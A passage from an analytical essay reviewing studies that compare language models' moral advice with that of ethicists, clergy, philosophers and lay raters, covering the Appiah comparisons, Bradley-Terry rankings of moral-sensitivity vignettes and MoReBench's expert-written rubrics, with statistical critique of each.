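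People who write to an ethics columnist have also done part of an ethicist's work already, by deciding that there is a moral problem and picking out the facts that seem to bear on it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this moral packaging in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them supplied cases in this form. Only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. A hospital ethicist would often begin by asking questions, but a columnist normally has to work with the letter. Comparing GPT-4o with a columnist therefore doesn't test how well either can identify a moral problem and find the relevant facts, an ability that might separate a good ethicist from a good writer of replies.

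### Good advice and a good text

The author of a text that deserves its rating may still not be a good adviser. *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that people often don't recognise good advice, and that they follow advisers they perceive as experts, whether or not they are. The problem is worse with moral advice, because moral claims feel more like facts than opinions, so advice with plenty of moral justification can seem especially compelling. If that is right, GPT-4o's heavier use of moral language may have raised its ratings for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

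The essay also describes experiments with a word-search game, in which players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers. This suggests that high ratings for advice needn't reflect expertise, and also that experts don't always give the best advice. GPT-4o could lack Appiah's understanding of ethics and still be more helpful to someone with a decision to make. To test this, researchers would have to track what happened to people who took the advice, whereas Dillion's and Howe's participants only read it.

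The essay also says that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and that a model is not a good long-term substitute for a friend. That seems true, but Appiah is also a stranger to his correspondents, so the point counts for little in comparing him with the model and is a better argument against replacing friends with either.

Consistency is a more serious problem for the claim to expertise. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* treats consistent advice on the same issue as an uncontroversial requirement for a reliable adviser, and reports that ChatGPT did not meet it. Maximilian Maier, whose research found a systematic yes–no bias in models' moral answers but not in people's, told PsyPost that the higher ratings in Dillion's study do not mean that the advice "is actually more sound". Human judgment is often inconsistent too,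 and Appiah might contradict himself if he answered the same letter twice. But a rater who sees a single reply to each letter cannot detect inconsistency in either adviser. A better test would send GPT-4o and Appiah the same dilemma several times, including versions told by the woman who wants to sell the house and by her brother, and compare the advice.

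## Ethicists, clergy, MBA students and lay raters judge the same advice

Dillion's and Howe's raters were all lay people. Meincke and colleagues showed the same replies to lay raters from Prolific, MBA students at the Wharton School, and a panel of academics and clergy. All three groups chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's more often than not, the lay raters by the widest margin. But the panel was too small to show whether academics and clergy closely agree with lay raters or sharply disagree.

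### Twenty letters and three groups of raters

The researchers collected these ratings in September and October 2023, using 20 letters that "The Ethicist" printed between May and August of that year. In one, a woman asks whether it was wrong to resell Taylor Swift tickets at a high markup. In another, a man raising three adopted grandchildren while his wife lives in an institution asks whether he may start a new relationship. The GPT-4 version they tested was trained on text up to September 2021, before any of these letters appeared.

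GPT-4 wrote one reply to each letter and had to imitate a sample of Appiah's prose. The sample was his answer to someone whose mother planned to leave nothing to children who married outside the faith. Appiah sets aside a point of religious law and says the real question is whether the plan is wise or decent. Such an example can teach a model how Appiah argues as well as how he sounds. The experiment therefore tested GPT-4 in the role of an ethicist, and it may answer ordinary users differently.

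The researchers had some people in each group score single replies, randomly selected from Appiah's or GPT-4's, on the seven-point usefulness scale. The others had to choose between the two replies to a letter. All the ratings were blind. The Prolific raters earned $15 and the experts $250, while the MBA students volunteered.

| | Lay raters | MBA students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usefulness, Appiah | 5.05 | 4.27 | 4.94 |
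| Mean usefulness, GPT-4 | 5.06 | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| Number of forced choices | 517 | 263 | 110 |
| Chose GPT-4's advice | 59.6% | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| Log-odds (95% interval) | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.73) | 0.06 (−0.29 to 0.41) | 0.21 (−0.67 to 1.10) |

The usefulness scores come from Terwiesch and Meincke's working paper, and the other figures come from the published version. The two versions differ slightly. In the working paper, lay raters chose GPT-4 60.2% of the time by raw count, and the forced-choice half had 12 experts, compared with 11 in the published version.

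The ratings are decent evidence that the raters as a whole found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. GPT-4 led by 0.11 points on the usefulness scale, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so a large advantage for Appiah is unlikely. The ratings are much weaker evidence about experts, because only six experts took part and they supplied only 60 of the roughly 800 ratings. Even if we treat those 60 as independent, the difference between the experts' average ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

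### How far apart were the experts and the lay raters?

The lay raters' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant and the experts' was not, but this doesn't show that the two groups differ. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the preference. A 55.5% preference among eleven experts could easily be non-significant even if experts in general liked GPT-4 as much as lay people do. The working paper's summary suggests a difference by saying that laypersons seem to favor the AI advice while experts have no preference, but the published paper attributes the experts' result to the small sample.

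To find out whether the groups differ, one has to estimate the difference directly. In log-odds it is 0.43 − 0.21 = 0.22. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published intervals imply standard errors of 0.59 / 3.92 ≈ 0.15 for the lay raters and 1.77 / 3.92 ≈ 0.45 for the experts. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.15² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.48,

and the interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 1.15. This is approximate, partly because both groups judged the same 20 letters and their errors are therefore not fully independent.

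If lay people in general choose GPT-4's advice about 60% of the time, as these raters did, the interval is consistent with experts in general choosing it anywhere from about 33% to about 76% of the time. Experts might therefore reject the model's advice most of the time, or they might choose it considerably more often than lay people do.

The experts' interval is so wide because each expert made about ten choices, and one person's choices tend to be similar. An expert who dislikes GPT-4's manner, for example, will probably vote against it repeatedly. The interval's width suggests that the 110 choices provided about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the true rates of choosing GPT-4 were 60% for lay people and 40% for experts, an experiment this imprecise would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference.

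Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. A study would need roughly 1,500 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 55%. That means at least 150 experts judging ten letters each, and in practice many more, since their choices would not be independent. At $250 per expert, fees alone would cost $37,500 or more.

A later experiment by the same researchers gives another reason not to read much into the gap. In it, 212 of the new Prolific participants chose between Appiah's and GPT-4's advice on the 20 letters without knowing the source. They picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, less often than the experts had. The two groups of lay raters therefore differed by about six points, more than the gap of about four between the first group and the experts.

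The particular letter mattered more than any of this. In the later experiment, the log-odds of choosing GPT-4 varied between letters with a standard deviation of about 0.62. A typical blind participant would choose GPT-4 about 69% of the time on a letter one standard deviation above the average and about 39% of the time on a letter one below. This variation also helps answer an objection that Terwiesch and Meincke raise themselves, that monkeys throwing darts would have produced a tie as well, because random choices would not have consistently favored the same author on the same letters.

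Variation between letters also makes the overall percentage a poor measure of disagreement. If experts and lay raters each chose GPT-4 55% of the time, they could still have chosen it on different letters, with experts preferring it on the letter about Taylor Swift tickets and lay raters preferring it on the one about the grandfather. A test of disagreement should compare the groups letter by letter, but the experts made only five or six choices per letter, which is too few.

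### Who counted as an expert

In an article about the published study, Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the panel was "probably the gold standard" of people who think about ethical problems all the time. The working paper, however, calls the selection somewhat arbitrary. Terwiesch and Meincke found most of the panel through personal networks. Five of the 18 were clergy, and the working paper describes the 13 academics as experts in "ethics and decision-making". Someone who studies how people make decisions may have no training in moral philosophy.

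Pastors have probably advised more people in the letter writers' position than most philosophers have, and may be better judges of what will help them. But pooling pastors with ethicists makes it harder to tell whether ethicists and lay people disagree. If philosophers disliked GPT-4's advice and pastors loved it, the pooled figure could be close to 55%.

Terwiesch and Meincke doubt that a different panel would have fundamentally changed the result. They may be right, but their data can hardly support the claim with so few experts.

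The lay raters were also atypical of the general public. The vast majority had at least a four-year degree, about a tenth had a doctorate or professional degree, and most said they had spent some time thinking about dilemmas like these. They also took the task seriously, spending a median of 29 minutes on the forced choices, compared with 39 for the experts. The gap between experts and lay raters might be larger if the lay raters had never given such questions much thought.

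### Useful advice and right advice

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton in 2023 that raters scored how useful the advice would be to them if they were the letter writer. Terwiesch and Meincke did not define "useful". They concede that some raters may have taken it to mean practical and others compassionate, and that they may have treated several qualities as one.

This wording could hide the disagreement that matters most here, because an ethicist can think that a reply is badly reasoned and still find it useful. In the trust-fund case, an ethicist might notice that GPT-4 ignores the husband's repeated assurances that his spouse need not work. But the man already finds the secret hard to bear and may need encouragement, which GPT-4 supplies. The ethicist might therefore pick GPT-4's reply as more useful to him but Appiah's as the better account of what he owes his spouse.

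The question also asks experts to put themselves in somebody else's position, which may lead them to set their training aside. If an ethicist and a lay rater both imagine being the worried husband and consider what would help, they will probably agree more than if each judged by their own standards.

There are still good reasons to ask about usefulness. People write to an advice column for help, and a morally faultless answer that they can't use doesn't fully meet that need. Asking which reply is "right" would also have encouraged experts to choose whichever matched their own theory. But a second question about the quality of the reasoning would have been easy to add, and a difference between a group's answers to the two questions would have been informative even with a small panel.

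### Appiah's "cultural average"

Appiah's explanation of the result is that GPT-4 is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If he is right, people trained in ethics should be less impressed than other raters by a reply that reproduces common opinion, because they have more practice in questioning it. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he agrees with Appiah and that models have become very good at "finding our sweet spots".

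The order of the three groups doesn't fit the prediction very well. The experts chose GPT-4 less often than the lay raters, but the MBA students, who had no special training in ethics, chose it least often. The gap between lay raters and MBA students is 0.37 in log-odds, with an approximate interval from −0.1 to 0.8. This is the closest the 2023 data come to a difference between groups, and expertise in ethics doesn't explain it.

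Carelessness may explain some of it. The researchers discarded responses given within 20 seconds of seeing a dilemma, which removed about 15% of the MBA students' responses, 3% of the lay raters' and none of the experts'. If some of the students' remaining choices were also hasty, they would have pulled the group toward 50%. The students also gave both authors' advice lower usefulness ratings, though Terwiesch and Meincke trace this mainly to a few dilemmas.

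Many of the letters also concern everyday fairness and tact, such as how to divide two concert tickets among four friends or what to say about a friend's weight loss. An ethicist might endorse common opinion on such questions after reflection, so we would expect experts to object to GPT-4's advice on only some of the letters.

Terwiesch and Meincke observe that averaging scores across many raters penalizes controversial advice. They suggest that someone facing a dilemma might do better with two replies rated 1 and 7, which average 4, than with a single reply rated 5, because the bad reply is easy to ignore. They add that GPT-4's training to be agreeable may have helped its scores.

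One could test Appiah's explanation by looking at the letters where his verdict differs from most people's. If raters prefer GPT-4's advice because it matches the average opinion, lay raters should prefer it most on those letters, and ethicists who accept Appiah's reasons should not.

### Telling raters who wrote the advice

The later experiment tested the effect of source labels. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 lay people to three groups, and each person saw five of the 20 letters. The first group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read both replies with truthful labels and chose the more useful one. The third group did the same without labels. The share choosing the human was 72.6% in the first group, 53.2% in the second and 46.3% in the third.

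Meincke and colleagues interpret the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% as people losing their aversion to AI once they see how good its advice is. They acknowledge, however, that the first group chose a source while the second judged two texts, so the question changed along with the information. Someone may want a human adviser in order to feel understood by a person and still think the AI's text is more useful.

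The drop from 53.2% to 46.3% is much cleaner evidence, since those two groups answered the same question about the same texts. Hiding the labels raised the odds of choosing GPT-4 by 38%. Participants who saw the labels rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points above GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. Those who didn't see them rated GPT-4's 0.11 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. A programming error prevented most of the attention checks from running, but inattentive participants would be more likely to shrink the effect than to create it.

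Many of the experts came to suspect that an AI was involved. If this suspicion lowered GPT-4's share among them as much as a label lowered it among lay people, it would more than explain the gap of 0.22 between the two groups. Suspicion may have had less effect than that. Terwiesch and Meincke think that raters may have become suspicious only at the end, when the survey asked how often they used ChatGPT, and almost all the experts remarked on how hard it was to tell GPT-4's advice from the human's.

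Four letters went against the general pattern: people who read the AI's advice were less likely to favor it than the first group, who had read no advice. One of these letters was about moving beach gear left unattended to reserve a spot, and another was about paying to enter a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Meincke and colleagues note that these letters were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah told the writers clearly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. So lay raters seem to notice when a reply avoids the question, at least when they can compare it with a more direct one.

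In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK advice by GPT-4o on six everyday dilemmas. They told half that it came from ChatGPT and half that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated the advice equally good under either name and it swayed them equally, although they considered Shields more reliable. Each person saw only one adviser. Labels may matter more when a human and a machine appear side by side, as they did for Meincke's participants, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

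People rated advice much higher when it recommended the generous option than when it recommended the selfish one. GPT-4o wrote one passage for each option in every dilemma. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. The selfish advice calls the higher price "a fair market opportunity" and assures him that his uncle will understand. The generous advice tells him to keep his word. On a 100-point scale, people who read only generous advice rated its quality at 79 on average, and those who read only selfish advice rated it at 39.

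The same model wrote both kinds of passage to the same length, so fluency can hardly explain a 40-point gap, and lay raters were evidently responding to content. It is harder to tell whether they were responding to moral quality, because most people presumably agree with keeping a promise to an uncle, and agreement alone would produce the same gap.

In another experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Persuasiveness is different from rated quality, but the result suggests that lay readers may reject absurd reasons without giving much credit to good ones. Ethicists evaluate arguments professionally, so a study that varied the reasons and kept the verdict fixed would be more likely to show a difference between ethicists and lay raters than one that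 asked them which reply was useful.

### Trained and untrained judges in medicine

Few studies in ethics compare expert and lay judgments of the same advice, but medicine has some. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which lay people and professionals judged ChatGPT's and sleep specialists' answers to questions about sleep. The lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and more empathetic. The professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. If ethicists and lay people differ about moral advice, they might similarly agree about its tone but disagree about its substance.

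But trained judges don't always favor their own profession. The same article cites research in which medical professionals preferred an AI's answers to those of doctors, and a study of relationship advice in which both therapists and lay participants thought well of ChatGPT's answers. In an experiment with no lay panel, *When AI Gives Advice* found that expert raters also preferred models' replies over Reddit comments, even though they often recognized the replies as machine-made.

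Hospital ethicists would be the natural judges of AI advice in clinical ethics, but most research there has measured something other than their ratings. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* gave five models 60 dilemmas and measured how much their yes-or-no answers varied. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* had three models and 12 physicians answer the same ethical questions. Neither study had ethicists and lay people score the models' responses.

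Two physicians gave the same answer 55.9% of the time, about as often as a physician and a model did (57.9%). The models had written the questions, which were hard by design. But if ethicists are similarly divided, a panel could split almost evenly between GPT-4 and Appiah even though every member felt strongly about the choice. That split wouldn't mean the experts found the two equally good.

### Philosophers and lay raters on moral alternatives

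In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both lay raters and people with training in philosophy, and tested newer models. They gave people and models dilemmas with two options and asked them to propose other options. A compromise keeps something important from each original option, while a reframed alternative changes what the conflict is about. If a nurse must either report a colleague who drinks or keep quiet, a compromise would be to report him unless he starts treatment within a week. A reframed alternative might be to ask the hospital for a confidential way to get help, so that nurses no longer face this choice alone.

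Each alternative described a single action in about 25 words, which left little room for padding. The human writers were graduate students or people with graduate degrees, but had no particular training in ethics. They each worked through at least 15 dilemmas in a session of about two hours. As in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, the models were compared with educated people writing quickly.

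Three groups judged the results. Sixty-one Prolific workers with at least a bachelor's degree made the paired comparisons. Two "expert evaluators" scored how well each alternative served its purpose, but Choi and colleagues had chosen them, for their skill at the task, from the people who wrote the human alternatives. The third group, the only one that resembles a panel of ethicists, consisted of three graduate-level philosophy specialists. They wrote checklists based on duty, consequences and virtue, and two of them scored each alternative on each checklist.

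Prolific workers and philosophy specialists both judged the moral merits of reframed alternatives. The table shows each source's average win rate in comparisons of moral acceptability and its average score across the checklist items.

| Source | Lay raters: comparisons won | Philosophy specialists: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.5% | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 53.8% | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 83.1 |
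| Human writers | 27.5% | 74.5 |

The two groups ranked the four sources in the same order. This is the best sign so far that people trained in philosophy and lay people can agree about models' moral responses, and unlike the 2023 panel, this one clearly had that training. But there were only four sources, and two were nearly tied, so the groups mostly agreed that GPT-5 came first and the human writers last.

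The agreement is also between different measurements. The lay raters said which of two alternatives they found more acceptable. The specialists answered questions such as whether an alternative carelessly sacrifices anyone's basic rights, and never had to say which one they preferred overall. Some of these questions are hard to answer from 25 words, such as whether the person would carry out the action willingly or whether a duty justifies it. Specialists have to guess, and they may give a smoothly worded alternative the benefit of the doubt.

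The two groups disagreed about feasibility. The lay raters ranked Qwen's reframed alternatives as the least feasible of the four, below the human ones, while the skilled annotators scored Qwen slightly above the human writers on both of their feasibility criteria. Neither group consisted of ethicists, so this disagreement is not evidence about the effect of philosophical training, but it shows that a preference for a model can depend on who is judging and which quality they are judging.

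The human alternatives did much better when people chose what to do instead of comparing texts. In another part of the study, participants picked the most appropriate response to a dilemma from its two original options and two new ones, a compromise and a reframed alternative. They chose one of the new options 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. This is not a controlled comparison, because the dilemmas differed between the two sets and Choi and colleagues had filtered GPT-5's proposals. But it raises the possibility that models' advantage in side-by-side ratings shrinks when people have to decide what to do.

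## Lay raters compare professional philosophers with language models

In the experiments described so far, Appiah was the only ethicist whose writing lay raters compared with a model's. Kilov and colleagues collected moral responses from professional philosophers and had lay raters compare those of nine philosophers with responses from six language models and from people with no training in philosophy. The raters found the philosophers' responses no better than the lay people's. Some models did worse than the lay people, although models had matched or beaten lay people in an earlier experiment with simpler cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

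### Five abilities and one number for each source

Each respondent, human or model, read a vignette (a short written case), listed up to five morally relevant features and divided 100 points among them by importance. They then explained why each feature mattered, said what the character should do, and named any further information that would help. In one vignette, a tech reviewer called Emma finds that a popular company's new product is poor and possibly harmful. A respondent might give 70 points to the risk to users and 30 to Emma's relationship with the company, recommend a critical review, and ask how serious the harm could be.

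Raters saw two responses to the same vignette and answered five questions, one for each ability. The ratings were blind, and the questions called every author a "participant". Raters were not asked whether the recommended action was right. The closest question was the fourth, about who had better combined their reasons into "clear, overall moral conclusions", but a response could do this well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

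Each rater compared only five pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these scattered choices into a ranking. If sources *i* and *j* score *b*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, the chance that *i* beats *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))).

For each of the five questions separately, the researchers estimated the scores that made the raters' choices most probable, with the lay respondents fixed at 0. In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying morally relevant features, so its chance of beating a lay response was 1 / (1 + exp(−0.33)), or about 58%. In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the same question, which gave it a chance of about 41%.

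The scores also predict how any two models would compare with each other. Claude scored 0.14 in the first experiment, so raters should have preferred GPT-4o to it about 55% of the time. This assumes that one number can sum up each source. If raters preferred philosophers to lay people, lay people to Claude and Claude to philosophers, the statistical model could only give all three similar scores.

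### Published vignettes

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published collections. These included Emma's and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can't afford the drug his dying wife needs. Twenty-two people from Prolific answered three vignettes each, and the researchers chose the best human response to each vignette. A group of 590 raters, 69% of them from the United States and Canada, compared the responses.

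No model did significantly worse than the lay respondents on any ability. Four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features, and GPT-4o also did better at weighting them, at giving reasons and at asking for missing information.

Kilov and colleagues give possible training-data overlap and moral packaging, in which the vignettes point out the morally relevant details, as two reasons to be cautious about this result. Emma's vignette, for instance, states that the product may harm users and that criticism may damage her relationship with the company, so a respondent could score well on the first question by copying that sentence.

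### New vignettes with irrelevant detail

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes, drawn from an unpublished collection of 351 narratives. The researchers picked 30 narratives and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove, among other things, language that signals what is morally at stake. An independent expert in moral philosophy chose the final 12, which contain a good deal of irrelevant detail.

In one, Ethan inspects homes for a cat rescue. He visits a home where boxes cover the floors and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The day is warm, a train passes, dogs bark, and Ethan is tall, slim and bisexual. The question is what he should do next. Readers have to infer that the children may be neglected, and a response that focuses on the cat misses the most important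 part of the story.

This is harder than Emma's vignette but still far from ordinary life, where nobody has summarized the situation in a paragraph. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that made models pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

The researchers recruited new lay respondents in the same way as before. They also recruited 12 moral philosophers employed in university departments, mostly through their own professional networks. Each philosopher answered three vignettes, and the researchers again chose the best response to each, which left nine philosophers in the experiment. There were 586 raters this time, 73% of whom lived in the United Kingdom.

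The table shows the results for identifying morally relevant features, with each source's chance of beating a lay response in brackets.

| Source | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
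| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting features. No source differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions, and Gemini did better than them at asking for missing information. Raters were told to judge reasons "in light of the features each participant has identified", so a participant who overlooked an important feature could do badly on the first question and still do well on the question about reasons.

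The smaller differences in the table are less certain than they look. If *K* sources are about equally good and raters compare each pair *m* times, the standard error of a difference between two sources is roughly √(8 / *mK*). The second experiment had eight sources and, at five comparisons per rater, about 105 comparisons per pair, which gives a standard error of about 0.10. The published significance levels imply about 0.07, and it is unclear why the two figures differ. If the standard error is 0.10, Claude's result is still clear, Gemini's is borderline, and DeepSeek's could easily be due to chance.

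On average, 73% of the people who judged the same pair on the same question chose the more popular response. This agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%. Still, 73% is higher than the overall scores would suggest, since even Claude's 41% corresponds to an average majority of only about 65%. This is probably because a source could win easily on one vignette and lose on the next, which makes 12 vignettes a small basis for ranking the sources. Seth Lazar, one of the paper's co-authors, calls the dataset "tiny" in a later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*

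### Did the irrelevant detail cause the drop?

Kilov and colleagues conclude that models do much worse when they have to find the relevant features among irrelevant ones. The experiments are weak evidence for this because much else changed between them. The second had different stories, less loaded language, different lay respondents and raters from another country. The change of respondents matters most, since every score is relative to their responses. If the second group of lay people wrote better responses, every model's score would fall even if its own responses were no worse.

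GPT-4o helped rewrite the vignettes, which may have made it easier for that model to pick out what matters in them. GPT-4o and o1, which comes from the same company, both compared well with the philosophers in the second experiment, but so did Llama 3.3, which had no such advantage.

A cleaner test is to give a model the same case with and without the irrelevant detail. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, both on its own and with distracting material. This material was extra detail within the case, or an emotional anecdote or unrelated chat placed before it.

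A program, rather than human raters, compared the lists. It converted each feature into a vector, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely each feature in one list matched its nearest counterpart in the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

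These results suggest that irrelevant detail affects newer models less, or that it was never the main cause of the drop in 2025. But the measure could miss a serious failure. For example, a model might list ten features of Ethan's case. After someone adds a distraction, it might list nine of them again, each with a similarity of 0.88, but omit the children, for which the nearest match scores only 0.6. The average would still be 0.85, close to the top of the reported range.

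A model that overlooked the children both times would look perfectly stable. The researchers acknowledge that generic lists would also pass, and that the test therefore needs separate evidence that models do well on the undistracted cases. Much of the evidence they cite comes from human comparisons like those by Aharoni, by Dillion and in their own first experiment. If lay ratings are a poor guide to moral quality, the new test is less reliable too, because it depends on this evidence.

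A model's verdict can also change even when its list is stable. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that unpleasant but irrelevant anecdotes could shift a small model's choices by more than 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases.

### Why did the philosophers do no better?

Kilov and colleagues had predicted that raters would find the philosophers' responses better, and they call the result surprising. They think it suggests that their lay respondents reasoned about these cases about as well as professional philosophers.

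They may be right. The vignettes are about families, friendships and jobs, and a philosopher has no obvious advantage in deciding whether to tell a friend that his daughter drives too fast. Academic ethics teaches people to construct and criticize arguments, which is different from noticing thin children in a cluttered house. Philosophers' judgments also show some of the same biases as other people's.

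It is also possible that the philosophers' responses were better and lay raters didn't see it. In Ethan's case, a lay respondent might write that the children need help and that Ethan's boss wants him to keep quiet. A philosopher might add that the boss has no authority to forbid him to report possible neglect, so her instruction is hardly a reason not to report it. Both responses mention the children and the boss, so a rater looking for relevant features could reasonably rate them equally. An ethicist would probably credit the philosopher for seeing how the two considerations are related.

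The raters could tell some responses apart, since they preferred lay people's to Claude's about 59% of the time. But they may have done so by style, which the experiment did not control for. Lazar now says that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway raters' choices between two responses. If the philosophers wrote drily, or the lay people warmly, the difference in style could have hidden a difference in substance.

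The format may also have hidden a difference between philosophers and lay respondents. Dividing 100 points among features suits people who add up moral considerations as weights, but it is awkward for those who think one consideration cancels another, as the philosopher in the example does about the boss's instruction. The format also helped the lay respondents by asking them for reasons, relative importance and missing information. Someone with training in ethics might cover all of these in a blank text box, while an untrained person might just write "call child services". Prompting people to reason carefully makes it harder to tell who would have done so anyway.

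The researchers also had more lay responses to choose from, about five for each vignette compared with three by philosophers. If quality is normally distributed and the researchers always picked the best response, the chosen lay response would be about 1.16 standard deviations above the lay average, and the chosen philosopher's response only about 0.85 above the philosophers' average. When several lay responses met the basic criteria, the researchers picked the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. The researchers included professional moral philosophers, so the raters saw only lay responses that had already impressed people with training in ethics, rather than typical ones.

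Language models may have written some of the lay responses. In their follow-up, Kilov and colleagues warn that AI-generated answers are contaminating online surveys, and cite a study in which up to 45% of submissions involved language models. There is no evidence that this happened with their own respondents. If it did, choosing long and persuasive responses to represent the public would have made it more likely that some of those chosen were AI-generated.

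Finally, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the philosophers. Their highest score was 0.10, for reaching clear conclusions. With a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so their real chance of beating a lay response could be from about 48% to 57%. The range for philosophers in general would be wider, because this one ignores how much these nine philosophers might differ from the rest of the profession.

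These experiments don't support the claim that models beat philosophers at identifying the morally relevant features of written vignettes, though Lazar writes that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at this. Philosophers wrote responses only for the second experiment. In that experiment, they identified these features about as well as lay people did, and no model did significantly better than lay people. The 2026 follow-up had no human responses to compare with the models'.

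The simplest way to narrow down the explanations would be for philosophers to rate the same pairs. If they clearly preferred the philosophers' responses, lay raters probably missed something, although philosophers might also just like the way their colleagues write. If they had no preference either, lay raters' lack of training would not explain the result, and the next step would be to drop the form and let everyone write freely. Kilov and colleagues recruited philosophers only to write responses, so we can't determine from their data which would happen. But they have put the models' responses online, so a panel of philosophers could now rate those and see whether it agrees with the lay raters that GPT-4o handled the published vignettes better than Claude did.

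## Language models scored against criteria written by philosophers

Ethicists can also judge models' responses without reading them, by writing rubrics that a computer can apply to any number of responses. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 1,000 cases. The final answers of 14 models from 2025 scored about 72 out of 100 on average. Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that such scores make the models look worse than they are.

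### How the philosophers wrote the criteria

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people they describe as experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had a doctorate, sometimes in law, and the others had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. They are closer to "ethicists" than the Wharton panel, which mixed academics with clergy.

The cases average 195 words. In 59% of them, a person faces a dilemma and the model has to advise them. In the rest, an AI system has to decide for itself what to do. In one of these, the system tutors students at a chess academy who have begun to rely on it too heavily. Only the advice cases resemble the material that lay raters have judged.

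For each case, an expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point, allow a yes-or-no answer and apply to most good responses, whatever their line of argument. The criteria also had to be specific to the case and not rely on any moral theory. The expert then assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What its criteria check | Share of criteria |
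|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Does the response find the relevant considerations? | 39% |
| Logical process | Does it weigh them against each other and justify the result? | 24% |
| Helpful outcome | Does it clarify the options and what to do? | 16% |
| Clear process | Is the reasoning systematic and well supported? | 13% |
| Harmless outcome | Does it avoid illegal or harmful advice? | 8% |

The expert also gave each criterion a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A response that fails a +3 criterion is fundamentally flawed or incomplete, while a +1 criterion describes a detail that would be nice to have. Negative weights are for mistakes, from a minor tangent (−1) to an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning (−3). About 91% of the criteria have positive weights.

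A second expert then reviewed the rubric. Reviewers could add missing criteria, split compound ones, merge duplicates and suggest new weights. They also had to remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. After a final check by the research team, the 1,000 cases had 23,018 criteria in total.

### Scoring an answer about a mountain

In one published case, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to go on to the summit. Alex, the most reliable climber, is mildly confused and slow to react, which suggests altitude sickness. Maya, a physiologist and a close friend of Alex, says she can monitor the symptoms. If the team turns back, it will lose its only chance this season to collect data that might help treat oxygen deprivation, but a rescue higher up would be nearly impossible.

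Suppose a model answers, "Turn back now. If Alex gets worse, the rest of you will have to look after a sick climber on the way down. You may lose your grant, but there will be other grants." The table applies shortened versions of five of the expert's 20 criteria to this answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | 3 |
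| Considers the burden of caring for Alex if the climb continues | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Considers the risk to grant funding | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Explains that turning back could jeopardize a life-saving treatment | +3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | No | 3 |

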